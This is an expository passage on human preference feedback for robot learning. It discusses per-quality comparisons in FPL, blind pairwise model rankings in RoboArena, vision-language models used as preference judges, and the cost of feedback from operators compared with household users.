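Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collect comparisons from people in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, but argue that asking which of two long attempts is better overall gives ambiguous answers. In one of their tasks, a robot moves toast from a tray to a plate. The robot might use its gripper's fingers instead of the spatula in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another. Two people might disagree about which attempt is better overall but agree about which is more hygienic.

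In the FPL method, people name the qualities they care about and compare the two attempts on each. For the toast task, people made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of attempts, or about five per pair, covering 41 qualities. Each judgement took about half as long as a single overall comparison, because people watched the videos only once for all five. At that rate, a person would still spend about two and a half times as long on each pair as on an overall comparison.

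As the robot improved, people judged it on finer details. When it was learning to fold shorts, they first checked whether it made each fold at all, and later looked at wrinkles and alignment. People comparing behaviours can start considering a new quality at any time, whereas a fixed rating scale would have to be extended to include it.

Torne and colleagues also compared overall preferences with success labels. The table shows how often a simulated robot put two objects in the correct containers in the correct order.

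| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Imitating the original demonstrations | 4% |
| Imitating demonstrations and successful attempts | 9% |
| Success labels and time, using advantages as in RECAP | 17% |
| Overall preferences, same number of pairs as FPL | 73% |
| Overall preferences, same number of judgements as FPL | 79% |
| FPL | 84% |

Comparisons did far better than success labels here, even when people gave only an overall preference. Few attempts in the original data fully succeeded, so most got the same label even if some came much closer than others. The laundry robot that Amin and colleagues trained on T-shirts and shorts already succeeded often, and success labels worked well for it. The best kind of feedback may therefore depend on how competent the robot already is.

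FPL's lead over overall preferences in this test is small compared with the uncertainty in the results. On four real tasks, FPL beat the next-best method by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 attempts per method on each task. The learning algorithm also mattered. The simulated robot succeeded only 18% of the time when Torne and colleagues averaged FPL's rewards for the different qualities and trained it with another standard algorithm.

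### Ranking robots in blind trials

Researchers also use comparisons to find out which robot model works best. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how evaluators at seven universities tested seven models on the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, an evaluator arranged a scene and chose a task, and a central server assigned two models without naming them. The evaluator ran both from nearly the same starting conditions, gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, and said which they preferred and why.

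The main reason for testing in pairs was that identical conditions are hard to recreate in different laboratories. If model A scores 70 in a tidy kitchen and model B scores 50 in a cluttered workshop, the difference may come entirely from the rooms. Testing both models in the same room mostly removes this effect, whether the evaluator compares them or scores each one.

The choice of task still affects how often each model wins. Atreya and colleagues treat a win for model A as A succeeding and model B failing. If A succeeds 50% of the time on a moderately hard task and B succeeds 20% of the time, A wins 40% of the trials and B wins 10%. On an easy task, where they succeed 95% and 90% of the time, A wins 9.5% and B wins 4.5%. An ordinary preference model would treat this variation between tasks as noise, so the researchers added task difficulty to theirs, along with each model's strengths on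 particular kinds of task.

RoboArena collected 612 paired comparisons. To check the ranking they produced, evaluators also ran the other five models on each task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The researchers then averaged each model's progress scores to produce a reference ranking. Rankings from the paired preferences matched this reference better than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

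This does not show that people's preferences are more accurate than their scores, because the reference ranking came from scores. Atreya and colleagues also ranked the models using only the progress scores from the paired trials, and that ranking agreed well with the reference too. Each model's reference score was the average of 612 ratings. If individual ratings had independent errors with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average would have a standard error of only about 1.2 points. Even noisy scores can therefore rank models well when many are averaged, but a household user will not give a robot that many ratings.

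Preferences captured differences that the scores missed. Evaluators regularly gave both models the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently. A separate speed score might have captured some of this, but only if the evaluators had known in advance that speed would matter. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of ranking.

*RoboColosseum* (2026) points out that RoboArena used only one type of robot, and that letting evaluators choose the tasks makes it hard to test one factor at a time. RoboColosseum also ranks models by paired trials in its open track, and can direct more trials to pairs whose order is uncertain. This is active querying applied to robot models, where each answer requires two physical trials.

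### When a model answers in place of a person

Developers can also use a vision-language model to judge from video which of two trajectories is better. This costs less than paying a person, and boredom doesn't affect the model's answers. But the model may miss the same things people miss, such as how hard a gripper is squeezing, and may make other errors of its own.

*VL-DPO* (2026) used a vision-language model to choose between possible paths for a self-driving car. It compared training on the model's choices with training on human preferences, adding each to ordinary imitation. The measures included RFS, which reflects how well the chosen path matches human raters' preferences (higher is better), and ADE, the average distance from a reference path (lower is better).

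| Source of preferences | RFS | ADE |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Vision-language model | 8.16 | 2.88 |

The model's preferences led to a slightly better RFS than the human preferences did, but a worse ADE. The better RFS may have come from the quantity of the model's data rather than its quality, since the model provided up to 11 pairs per scene and the human data provided three. Without any imitation, the model's preferences gave an RFS of only 7.44.

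RFS doesn't show how often the model and a person would pick the same path. RoboArena reports how often the language model GPT-4o agreed with a human expert, but the task was to sort robot tasks into categories such as picking up objects or using tools. They matched on 94.6% of 448 samples. Recognising that a robot is using a spatula is much easier than deciding whether it used the spatula well.

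A model's rate of agreement with people's comparisons would also need to be judged against how often people answer wrongly. Lyu and colleagues estimated that people using the ordinary interface in their study picked the wrong motion in about 12% of their answers. At that error rate, even a model that always predicted the motion a person preferred would match only about 88% of that person's answers.

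### Paid operators and household users

Developers' choices are limited evidence of what people do well, because those choices also depend on cost and existing tools. If an operator costs $25 an hour, 3,500 hours of steering costs $87,500, not counting time spent resetting the scene. A company may find that cheap for data it can reuse in every later model. Zhang and colleagues let a program choose between trajectories because people cost too much. Most developers also already have software for imitating demonstrations.

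The operators also differ from the people who will use the robots, because companies can train operators, give them leader arms and discard their bad recordings. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık writes that adapting a generalist model to a new task usually takes hundreds of demonstrations, which he considers impractical for everyday users. He recommends easier kinds of feedback, including ratings as well as comparisons, but acknowledges that each answer carries so little information that a robot may need an impractical number of them.

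Teaching the toilet-cleaning robot would take a household user about 6 hours and 40 minutes, the total for its 200 demonstrations of about a minute and a half each and its 50 corrections of about two minutes each. Comparisons could not replace most of that work, since someone first has to show the robot how to hold the sponge. If the manufacturer had already done so, the owner could use comparisons to teach the robot how fast or how thoroughly she wants it to clean. Twenty comparisons would take her about 15 minutes at 44 seconds each, the pace of the participants with paralysis who watched the kitchen robot.
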